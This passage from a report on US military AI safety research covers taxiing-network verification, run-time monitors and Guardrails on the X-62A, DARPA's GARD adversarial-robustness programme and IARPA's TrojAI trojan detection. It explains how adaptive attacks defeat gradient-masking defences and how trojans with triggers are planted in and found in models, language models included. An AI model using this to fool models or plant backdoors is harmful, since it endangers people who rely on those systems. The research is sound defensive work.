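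Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would stay on the runway from any starting position if its heading error was reasonably small. If the error was under 10 degrees, the aircraft would settle near the centre within 16 seconds. The method was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards. Because the method is conservative, this does not prove that those aircraft would leave the runway, though some probably would.

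The proof covers only pictures that the drawing network can produce. The group trained that network on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway and left other weather and times of day for later work, so the proof may not cover an afternoon shadow, for example. It also does not cover camera noise. *SAVER* (2024) describes a test of the taxiing problem with random noise in every pixel. An aircraft that started 5 m from the line and taxied 100 m was less than 90 per cent likely to get within 1 m of it.

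Another approach is to work out how accurate the network needs to be without verifying the network itself. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet by analysing the controller and the aircraft, then deriving conditions that the network's estimates must meet. This avoids the problem of network size, but someone still has to check whether the network meets the conditions on a real runway.

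### Noticing unfamiliar images

A network gives an answer for any image, even one unlike its training data. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a separate statistical model, built under an Assured Autonomy contract, that estimates how far to trust the answer. The model uses the current image, the network's estimates, and the aircraft's likely position a moment earlier to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline. When its built-in detector flags an image as unlike the training data, the model gives that image less weight and its uncertainty grows.

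The model also predicts about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would need to run off the side after crossing the 2 m limit. If the predicted chance of being outside the limit is 30 per cent or more, the system no longer counts the taxi as safe and can slow down or stop. The researchers and their industrial partners chose 30 per cent by engineering judgement. With a lower threshold the aircraft would stop too often, and with a higher one it might stop too late.

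They tested the model on a network trained only on clear-weather images. On simulated images of an overcast day at 12:15, the network's own estimates revealed 1 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 m off. The separate model caught 99 per cent, but it also raised a false alarm in 20 per cent of the safe cases. On clear images at 11:45, it caught 80 per cent of the dangerous cases, compared with 20 per cent for the network's own estimates.

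### Taking over in time

Run-time assurance is designed on the assumption that the neural network will sometimes be wrong. A monitor tracks the aircraft, and a simpler controller takes over before the network's mistake can do harm. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains why Collins Aerospace chose this approach for taxiing. The civil standard for aircraft software requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else, partly by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and checking that their tests exercise all of it. A neural network's code is the same general arithmetic whether the network works well or badly, so these checks reveal almost nothing.

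The Collins system could issue commands to continue normally, slow down, or halt. To test it, the team deliberately trained a network poorly, using only morning images, and ran it in a simulation set at four in the afternoon. The network began to steer the aircraft off course, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The team got the same result at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images. Because the team chose the defects, these demonstrations do not provide a failure rate.

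A monitor has to act while there is still room to stop. If an aircraft is moving at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes at rate *a*, it needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. At 10 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², this is

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 2) = 5 + 25 = 30 m

So the monitor must act before the room ahead falls below 30 m. If it checks only three times a second, the aircraft can travel another 3.3 m between checks, and the limit should be about 33 m.

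On a runway, an aircraft covers much of this distance along the tarmac rather than towards the edge. An aircraft pointing 15 degrees away from the centreline moves 7.8 m sideways while it travels 30 m. If the edge is 10 m from the centreline, as on the runway that the Stanford group used, the monitor has to start braking by the time the aircraft is 2.2 m off the line. At 5 m/s, the stopping distance is only 8.75 m, or 2.3 m sideways, so the aircraft can be up to 7.7 m off the line before it has to brake. The command to slow down therefore gives the network more time to correct itself and avoids many unnecessary stops.

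Boeing and the research teams also tested their methods on a real aircraft. DARPA reported that the system detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered round it. When the researchers disturbed or blocked the camera feed, the system stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue.

### When the monitor is wrong

The calculation assumes that the monitor has the right speed and position. If its speed sensor reads 9 m/s when the true speed is 10 m/s, it will calculate a stopping distance of 24.75 m and brake 5.25 m too late, and the aircraft will reach the edge or the obstacle still moving at 4.6 m/s. A position error has a similar effect. If the monitor's estimate of the distance to the edge could be wrong by 1 m, the engineers have to add 1 m to the margin, and the aircraft pointing 15 degrees off course would have to halt only 1.2 m from the centreline.

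The Collins team dealt with this by measuring position in several ways. The preferred monitor adds up GPS velocity readings. A second finds the painted centreline with conventional image-processing software, and takes over if GPS fails or becomes less certain. If neither is available, a third adds up acceleration readings from the aircraft's inertial sensors. A fourth checks whether the current images resemble the network's training data, and helps determine when the system can return to normal operation after slowing or stopping. The team used a formal specification to generate the software that chooses among the monitors, along with a proof that the software follows the specification's rules.

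That proof does not guarantee that a monitor's own error estimate is right. A sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s produces a position error of 1 m after ten seconds. Inertial errors grow faster, because a constant acceleration error produces a position error that grows with the square of the time. The centreline software occasionally corrects the GPS estimate, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of those two estimates. So if the software misidentifies another line as the centreline with high confidence, its error can pass to both the GPS and inertial estimates. A dirty lens could also cause errors in the centreline software and the neural network at the same time.

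Stopping is a sensible last resort on an empty taxiway, but less so on a runway where another aircraft is about to land, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. An opponent might also deliberately interfere, for instance by jamming GPS.

Cofer raised the more basic question of whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are simpler than the learned component. They can for taxiing, because the danger depends on a distance that several instruments can measure. But a drone's vehicle-recognition model is much harder to monitor. To detect when the model misclassifies a bus as a tank, the monitor would need another way to tell them apart, and if engineers had a simple and reliable one, they would not need the model.

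### The assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For the taxiing aircraft, the main claim might be that the aircraft will not run off the side of the runway. This depends on smaller claims, such as that a monitor will detect a dangerous drift, that the selecting software will choose a suitable monitor, and that the brakes will stop the aircraft in the distance available. Test results, proofs and measurements support these smaller claims.

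Collins Aerospace, with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, connected its case to a formal model of the system's design so that software could check parts of the argument. Each component had a contract. For example, the braking contract might guarantee a stop within 30 m, assuming the aircraft is moving at no more than 10 m/s. If an engineer later raises the permitted speed to 12 m/s, the software can detect that the assumption no longer holds.

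An assurance case written before delivery can become out of date, so Asaadi and colleagues proposed a *dynamic assurance case*. People would revise the written argument between missions, because its purpose is to convince other people. During a mission, the calculated probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline would keep changing, and the aircraft would act on it.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), a later study of the taxiing problem, uses the example of an aircraft moving at 25 knots (12.9 m/s) on a wet runway at dusk, with low visibility. It lists a faulty controller and hidden centreline markings among the causes of danger. Writing down such conditions exposes assumptions that are easy to miss in a calculation. At 25 knots, the aircraft in the braking example would need about 48 m to stop. If the wet surface halved its braking, it would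 need about 89 m, and a monitor set for 30 m would be useless.

After the first phase, Neema said important work remained before any of these technologies could be deployed. The second phase was to cover more hazards and larger systems, and to make the technologies better at handling changes in the environment. Collins moved on to collision avoidance in the air, where its system had to keep a safe distance from other aircraft.

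### Learned pilots in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, aimed to develop AI that could fly in air combat and that pilots would trust. Its test problem was dogfighting, which is close combat between fighters. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, agents from three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew a real aircraft, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 called the X-62A. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, and saved a year or more by skipping that step.

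It could do this safely because the X-62A had protections that did not depend on the AI. A safety pilot on board could disconnect the agent at any time. Automatic "safety trips" also cut off experimental software when the aircraft neared its limits. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team had left the trips alone while handing the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". As a result, the testers rated the risk of every test as "no greater than just normally flying an F-16."

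The team made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights.

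That is good evidence that a careful team can test learned software in a fast aircraft without hurting anybody, but much weaker evidence about the software by itself. The program kept changing, and even 21 successful flights with one unchanged program would show only that it needed intervention on fewer than about one flight in seven. Kohler's report does not give the outcomes of the dogfights or the number of times the automatic trips cut in.

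Before an agent could fly, it had to meet standards based partly on winning. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the participating companies, lists a kill rate above 90 per cent in offensive matches and a death rate below 10 per cent in defensive ones. Other measures covered smooth control and the forces on the aircraft, and pilots judged whether they could predict and understand what an agent was doing. To study trust more directly, researchers at the University of Iowa put sensors in the cockpits of L-29 jets and measured pilots' physical reactions to the AI.

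The tests left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, and flew only air-to-air missions. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that the aircraft has since used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position against a T-38 jet.

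### Automatic limits in flight

In September 2024, the X-62A also flew tests of a more advanced form of run-time assurance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a system that lets a pilot or AI fly close to a limit and takes control gradually. It keeps a backup manoeuvre ready, usually a 180-degree turn at constant height. Many times during a flight, it simulates the aircraft starting this manoeuvre immediately and finds the smallest margin, *h*, between the simulated path and any limit. As long as *h* is above zero, the manoeuvre can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

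A fighter flying at 200 m/s and banked at 60 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 2.4 km. If it is heading straight for a boundary, it must start turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. The equivalent distance for the taxiing aircraft was 30 m.

Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is

λ = e^(−β*h*)

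where β sets how early the system begins to intervene. When β*h* is 3, the backup has a share of 5 per cent and the pilot barely notices it. At 0.7 the shares are about equal, and when *h* reaches zero the backup has full control. The researchers proved that this rule keeps an aircraft inside its limits for good, provided that the aircraft behaves like their mathematical model.

The team tested Guardrails at 14 test points over five flights, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 *g*, and the aircraft exceeded it by a fraction of a *g*. The team counted all 14 test points as successes, but the overshoot shows that the real aircraft behaves differently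 from the model used in the proof. For load limits, Guardrails only capped the command, which is enough in the model because the modelled aircraft never overshoots. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

Guardrails can supervise either an AI or a human pilot, but only humans flew against it in these tests. In an earlier study of a related method, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a detailed model of the X-62A, but only in simulation. A learned pilot may reach the limits of the safety system in ways that a test pilot does not think of, so tests with humans only partly substitute for tests with an AI.

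### The AI-flown F-16s of July 2026

The X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft, but DARPA and the Air Force have also converted a group of ordinary F-16s to fly with AI under their VENOM programme. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that pilots began check flights at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026, and that an AI agent controlled one of the aircraft in flight a month later.

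According to DARPA (2026), the conversion kit operates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit, watches the AI and can retake control with a switch. This is a sound safeguard for a test flight, as long as the pilot notices a problem in time. If the pilot needs two seconds to understand the problem and reach the switch, a jet flying at 300 m/s will travel 600 m in that time.

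The F-16s will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which is to test several AI agents together in combat beyond visual range. In such combat, an agent must act on incomplete sensor data, and a safety pilot will often have no better information. The pilot can see that a jet is diving too steeply, but it is harder to tell that an agent has misidentified a distant aircraft, a difficulty the Patriot crews also faced in 2003. James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

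DARPA expects the results to help the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside human pilots. Those aircraft will have no safety pilot on board, so software will have to do that job. Guardrails has shown that software can enforce limits on an aircraft's height, position and *g*-forces, but it was not built to judge an agent's choice of target.

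## 2019 to 2024: defending models against deceptive inputs and hidden triggers

An agent's choice of target depends on models that an enemy has good reason to deceive. In 2019 two American agencies announced programmes on this problem. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) dealt mainly with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool a model in use. TrojAI, run by the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), aimed to detect trojans planted in a model before delivery. Both programmes put much of their effort into testing defences, because researchers had often wrongly believed that a defence worked.

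### What GARD set out to do

In DARPA's launch announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), programme manager Hava Siegelmann said that the field had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". The solicitation described an arms race that attackers were winning, in which researchers would publish a defence against one kind of attack and somebody would soon get past it with another. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable and defences that would hold against broad classes of attack. It planned 48 months of work in three phases.

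DARPA separated the development of defences from their testing so that no team would evaluate its own work. Several teams would work on theory and defences, one contractor would build a test platform, and a government evaluator would set the tests. No company could win contracts for both defences and the platform.

Each test had a *scenario*, which specified what the attacker knew and could alter. Suppose an enemy wants a drone's model to label its tanks as buses. If the enemy has recovered the model from a crashed drone, it can read every parameter, which researchers call *white-box* access. With *black-box* access, it can only submit pictures and see the labels that come back. With neither, it can develop camouflage using its own model and hope that it also fools the drone's. The scenario also specified whether the attacker altered the digital picture or the physical object, for example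 by painting a tank. DARPA wanted at least one test with physical objects in every phase. Every team building defences had to protect still images and either audio or video, and later phases were to add several sensors at once.

The scoring used four measurements of a model's accuracy:

- *N*, with no attack and no defence
- *P*, under attack with no defence
- *B*, under attack with an existing defence
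- *M*, under attack with the new defence

One score was the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovered, (*M* − *P*)/(*N* − *P*). The other compared the new defence with the existing one, (*M* − *P*)/(*B* − *P*). For example, suppose the drone's model is right 90 per cent of the time normally and 10 per cent under attack. An existing defence raises that to 30 per cent and a new one to 70. The new defence has recovered 60 of the 80 lost points, a share of 0.75, and it has done three times as well as the old one. DARPA's targets rose steeply:

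| Phase | Share recovered | Improvement, images | Improvement, audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The difficulty of meeting the improvement targets depended heavily on how well the existing defence worked. If it already recovered 40 per cent of the lost accuracy, even a perfect new defence would score only 2.5 and miss the final target for images. A score of 100 was possible only if the existing defence recovered less than 1 per cent. That was conceivable for audio, since DARPA believed that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio model or a defence against one.

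DARPA's later announcement of the programme's tools includes no scores against these targets. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. That description compares the defences with others but doesn't indicate how often attacks would still succeed.

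The solicitation excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets. It also excluded general robustness to noise, on the grounds that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance. These choices made the research easier to publish and share, but left others to test whether a defence that worked on public photographs would work on a drone's infrared video.

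### Armory and its companions

The test platform, Armory, came from the company Two Six Technologies. Researchers can use it to test a defence against known attacks in different scenarios. DARPA (2021) released it to the public with several related tools. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that IBM started before GARD and that the programme expanded. The toolbox covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, and attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data. The APRICOT dataset lets researchers test object detectors against *adversarial patches*, printed patterns that an attacker can stick on or near an object.

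Google contributed a set of "test dummies", defences that its researchers knew to be broken. Each represents a common idea in the field, and newcomers can practise finding its flaw. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD by then, compared this openness to cryptography, where designers publish their methods so that others can try to break them. He wanted researchers to learn "how to avoid common mistakes", and the most common was testing a defence against attacks that were not designed with that defence in mind.

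### How a broken defence passes its test

The usual white-box attack proceeds in small steps. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the model's score for "bus", shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the model sees it. Rounding usually removes a tiny change to a pixel, so the calculation gives zero for nearly every pixel and the attack stalls. The defence gets an excellent score, although pictures that fool the model still exist very close to the original. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating which way to step and put it back when checking the result. Researchers call this an *adaptive* attack.

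In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradients attackers use to find deceptive inputs. They broke six of these completely and the other in part. After that, people who proposed defences began to include adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence, in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) got past all 13 of the newer defences they tested. They had picked the 13 to illustrate different strategies, so the result does not mean that every published defence fails, but it does mean that the inventors' own attempts to break a defence are poor evidence that it works.

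A model may withstand an attack only because the attack is weak, so the accuracy that testers measure under attack is an upper limit on the true figure. One remedy is to test every model with the same strong attacks. *RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, found more weaknesses than the original tests in almost every case. The paper introduced a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also invites submissions of adaptive attacks. The RobustBench software guide asks for defences that use no randomness or search while the model is running, since these features often make attacks harder without making the model more robust.

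The best-known ranking, RobustBench, uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice. The leading model, from 2024, was trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. It labels 93.7 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and 73.7 per cent under attack. With 100 categories, the leading model uses a method from 2023 and labels 75.2 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and 42.7 per cent under attack. These conditions are easy for a defender because the pictures are small and the rules limit the attacker to faint changes.

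The rankings also contain a recent example of the old mistake. The MeanSparse method ranked first on the ten-category test, scoring 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack. Testers then ran an attack that replaced the method's extra step with a smoother one when calculating directions, as in the rounding example. The score fell to 73.1 per cent and the model dropped to second. The same thing happened on the harder test, where its score fell from 44.8 to 42.3 per cent. These losses are far smaller than those of the earlier defences, partly because MeanSparse builds on models that were already fairly robust.

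GARD's design dealt with only part of this difficulty. DARPA told its teams to rely on published attacks and not to invent new ones. The company that built the platform could adapt a published attack to a scenario, but a thorough test needs someone to study each defence and design an attack specifically for it. Armory can quickly show that a defence is weak, but an enemy with the same software and a few months to work may still defeat a defence that survives every attack in Armory.

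### A guarantee from random noise

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated size can change the model's answer. The interval method that verifiers used on small taxiing networks can give such proofs, but it works poorly on large ones. *Randomised smoothing* works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

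To label a picture, the system makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel of each one. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model labels each copy, and the system returns the most common label. Let *p*A be the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the most common label, say "tank", and *p*B the probability that it gives the second most common, say "bus".

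If an attacker moves the original picture a distance *r*, the noisy copies move with it. But the new cloud of copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the labels cannot change too much. Write Φ(*z*) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. In the worst case, the probability of "tank" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *r*/σ) and that of "bus" rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *r*/σ). The label is safe until the two are equal, which happens at

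*r* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so *r* is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. No change smaller than that can switch the classifier's label from tank to bus.

The system can only estimate *p*A from the copies. By the 3/*p* rule, about 300 copies must all be labelled "tank" to give 95 per cent confidence that *p*A is at least 0.99, so the drone's computer would have to run its model about 300 times for every picture. Running it 10,000 times, with every copy still labelled "tank", would raise the guaranteed distance only to about 1.7.

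The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is fully bright. A typical picture for such a model has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 values. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over all of them, each one moves by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee.

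A painted vehicle is far outside the guaranteed distance. Suppose a pattern on the tank covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5. The distance is then about 43, some 37 times the guaranteed one. To cover it at the same *p*A, the noise would need a standard deviation of more than 18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would hide the tank completely. Even modest noise hides detail that the model needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for only 49 per cent of pictures at distances of up to 0.5.

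The guarantee also covers only the stability of the model's label, not whether the label is correct. If the model labels a snow-covered bus as a tank in 99 copies out of 100, the guarantee applies equally to that mistake. It covers the model as delivered, so a model with a valid certificate can still contain a trojan that responds to a yellow square on the turret. GARD's solicitation had already noted that defences against changes of a fixed size and type leave other attacks open. The method is useful where an enemy can make only faint changes to a digital signal, but tanks are seldom disguised that way.

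### TrojAI's rounds

TrojAI addressed the situation of a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot see how the supplier trained it. The programme began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results at length.

IARPA ran the work as a series of competitions. For each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained a large set of models, planted trojans in about half, and divided them into three groups. It published one group, identifying the models with trojans, so that research teams could develop detection software. It kept another on a closed server for the official test, and held back the third to check whether teams had tuned their software to that test. Over the programme, NIST made 19,264 models for 27 sets.

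Each team packaged its detector as a single file and sent it to NIST, whose server ran it on the hidden models in a virtual machine with no network connection. The team got back scores and logs, and could submit again about every 12 hours. NIST kept the test models to itself so that researchers couldn't inspect them by hand, because the aim was software that works without an expert watching. Outsiders could also enter through a public leaderboard.

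NIST also had to make sure that detectors were finding trojans rather than other flaws. A badly trained model makes consistent mistakes that look like a trojan's effects, and even a clean model can be vulnerable to adversarial patches. NIST therefore trained its models to be accurate and, as far as it could, resistant to adversarial examples. It often also trained them on correctly labelled near misses, such as a trigger on the wrong kind of road sign. The trojan then responded only to the exact combination, so a detector that found roughly the right pattern might fail to activate it.

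At first the main score was *cross-entropy*. The detector gives a probability that a model contains a trojan, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Answering 50 per cent every time gives a penalty of 0.69 per model. If the detector gives a clean model a 90 per cent chance of having a trojan, the penalty is 2.3, and at 99 per cent it is 4.6. The penalty for overconfidence was so large that one entry in August 2020 averaged 6.19, far worse than guessing, although it ranked the models better than chance. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and capping the extreme ones.

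The programme later made the *area under the curve* (AUC) its main score. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It measures detection more directly, but someone still has to choose the score that counts as a warning. AUC also does not depend on how common trojans are, though the share of warnings that are correct does. If a detector catches 90 per cent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, 90 per cent of its warnings are correct when half the models have trojans. If a ministry buys 1,000 models and only one has a trojan, the same detector will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct warning.

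### What the detectors could find

The teams settled on two main approaches. *Weight analysis* calculates statistics from a model's parameters and compares them with those of models known to be clean or trojaned. It is fast and does well on small models, but in large ones the trojan's traces are too faint to detect reliably. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find a trigger. For the drone, the software would search for a small patch that makes the model label every picture of a tank as a bus, repeat this for other pairs of labels, and report a trojan if some patch worked suspiciously well. Trigger inversion takes much more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions.

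These are the best scores for trigger inversion in some of the rounds:

| Round | Task of the models | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classify images | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judge the sentiment of a text | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Find objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classify images | 216 | 0.86 |
| July 2023 | Act in a simple game world | 238 | 1.00 |
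| February 2024 | Spot hostile network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generate text | 12 | 1.00 |

The scores do not rise steadily, because NIST kept changing the task and generally made it harder. It also gave the teams fewer models to learn from, publishing 1,000 in the first round and 12 in April 2024. That was partly deliberate, since a real buyer may have only one model to examine.

BAIT, software from a team led by Purdue University, achieved the perfect score for text-generating models by looking for the planted response, because there are far too many possible trigger phrases to search. It starts from each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary and follows the most likely continuation. A model with a planted sentence tends to continue through that sentence with high confidence, even when no trigger is present, whereas a clean model's continuation soon becomes uncertain.

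But the official test had only 12 models. Twelve correct verdicts would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 22 per cent. And the trojans were of the easiest kind to find, with fixed phrases that produced fixed replies more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers later collected 12 models whose trojans worked less reliably. They ran the four best detectors on them, all of which had scored 1.00 in the round. The scores varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, so a weaker trojan may be the better choice. (In an earlier round, with question-answering models, weaker trojans had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.)

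Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about language models than the scores alone would suggest. They call today's largest models an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and because the programme only tested models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Detectors also tended to do best on the kind of models their makers had been studying. NIST took detectors from three consecutive image rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's software did well in its own round and poorly in both of the others, while another team's entries transferred better with each new round. Detectors usually did better on the published models than on hidden ones, which is a sign of overfitting. They did about equally well on the test models and the ones NIST had held back, so the teams had not tuned their detectors to the test models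 by submitting repeatedly. Later analysis found that many detectors still worked on a new network design but were very sensitive to training details that a buyer would rarely know about a supplier's model, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

Researchers found that even clean models contain something like trojans. If most photographs of cows in the training data show grass, a model may come to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut without having planted it. When detectors flagged these models, NIST had to count the alarms as false positives because nobody had tampered with the models. But a drone that mistakes buses for tanks whenever a certain shadow falls on them would endanger the passengers even if nobody had planted the flaw, so the alarm would be warranted.

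### Taking a trojan out

A buyer who finds a trojan in an expensive model may want to repair it, and IARPA added repair rounds late in the programme. It scored each repair on *fidelity*, which is the share of the trojan's effect removed multiplied by the share of normal accuracy kept. For example, a repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

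For image classifiers, the research institute SRI built software that corrects a model's internal signals as the model runs. It scored above 0.9, while deleting suspicious connections scored 0.52. Repairing language models was much harder. In a published snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the best of seven entries scored 0.52, not far above the 0.45 scored by NIST's example code, and the triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 40 per cent, but the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell to 25 per cent, about what random guessing would score.

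Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a trojan completely. They recommend that organisations combine several protections, including checks on where models and data came from and monitoring after deployment. They also recommend that a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use. For a defence ministry, checking a model's origin is therefore at least as important as scanning it.

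### From DARPA to the Pentagon's AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was an obvious user for GARD's tools within the department, because some of its staff help military programmes test their models. The Pentagon set up the office in 2022 to speed up the adoption of AI. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022), a set of slides from August of that year by the office's head of testing, listed Armory among the office's current tools. The slides also set out plans for a Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a shared collection of testing software for the whole department.

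JATIC was meant to help individual programmes that were building their own test tools, which often did not work together, according to *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, one of the contractors. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) adds that many military testers knew little about AI and lacked tools for realistic conditions. JATIC would make existing research software reliable enough for these testers to use. It concentrated on testing models in isolation, starting with those that classify images or find objects in them. Its list of tools included Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software that simulates natural disturbances in an image, and software that looks for wrongly labelled data.

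IBM then produced HEART, a version of the toolbox for military testers. It contains a selected part of the original, with guides and a simple interface for people who write little code. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a short web page about the tool, mentions drones and surveillance among the uses IBM had in mind. Somebody took over the software and paid to adapt it after the original research had finished, which is a good deal more than most research programmes achieve.

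GARD was ending by then. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. DefenseScoop reported in March 2024 that DARPA had given some of the tools to CDAO, which could adapt them to military needs. Turek called CDAO a natural partner because it could pass the tools on to the whole department.

There is little evidence that anyone used them on a military system. Elliott's slides describe uses of two other tools, one in tests for several military programmes that apply AI to video and the other in tests of software that detects objects in video. For Armory, they describe the design and name the organisations that built it. Elliott ended by asking the audience, "Do these tools provide value to you?" CDAO's 2024 slides report strong demand for shared testing software and invite officials to sign up for access, but they name no programme that had run Armory or changed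 a model because of it.

Military programmes rarely publish their test results, least of all the ways an enemy could fool their equipment, so some may well have used the tools without saying so. There are also reasons to expect that uptake was slow. DARPA had developed the tools on public data, and in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, early 2022), Draper described them as a way to spread knowledge to developers in general. A related programme was to focus more specifically on the military.

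By March 2025 the department had a library for attacking models in the laboratory but no established way of attacking them in the field. In slides for companies interested in its SABER programme, DARPA (2025) listed the phases in which military testers attack a system's ordinary computer security, and marked the equivalent phases for AI "does not exist". SABER was to supply them by attacking whole vehicles, where distance, weather and camera movement can degrade a deceptive pattern before it reaches the model.

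## 2020: the review that found most programmes silent on safety, and the reasons given

GARD and Assured Autonomy are easy to find in a budget because each was devoted entirely to safety or security, but it is much harder to tell how the hundreds of other American research programmes on autonomy and AI dealt with these subjects. In October 2020, Konaev and colleagues read the descriptions that the armed services and DARPA send to Congress and concluded that most programmes' descriptions did not mention safety and security attributes. They based this conclusion on judgement rather than a count. Theirs appears to be the only public review of its kind.

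### The search of the budget books

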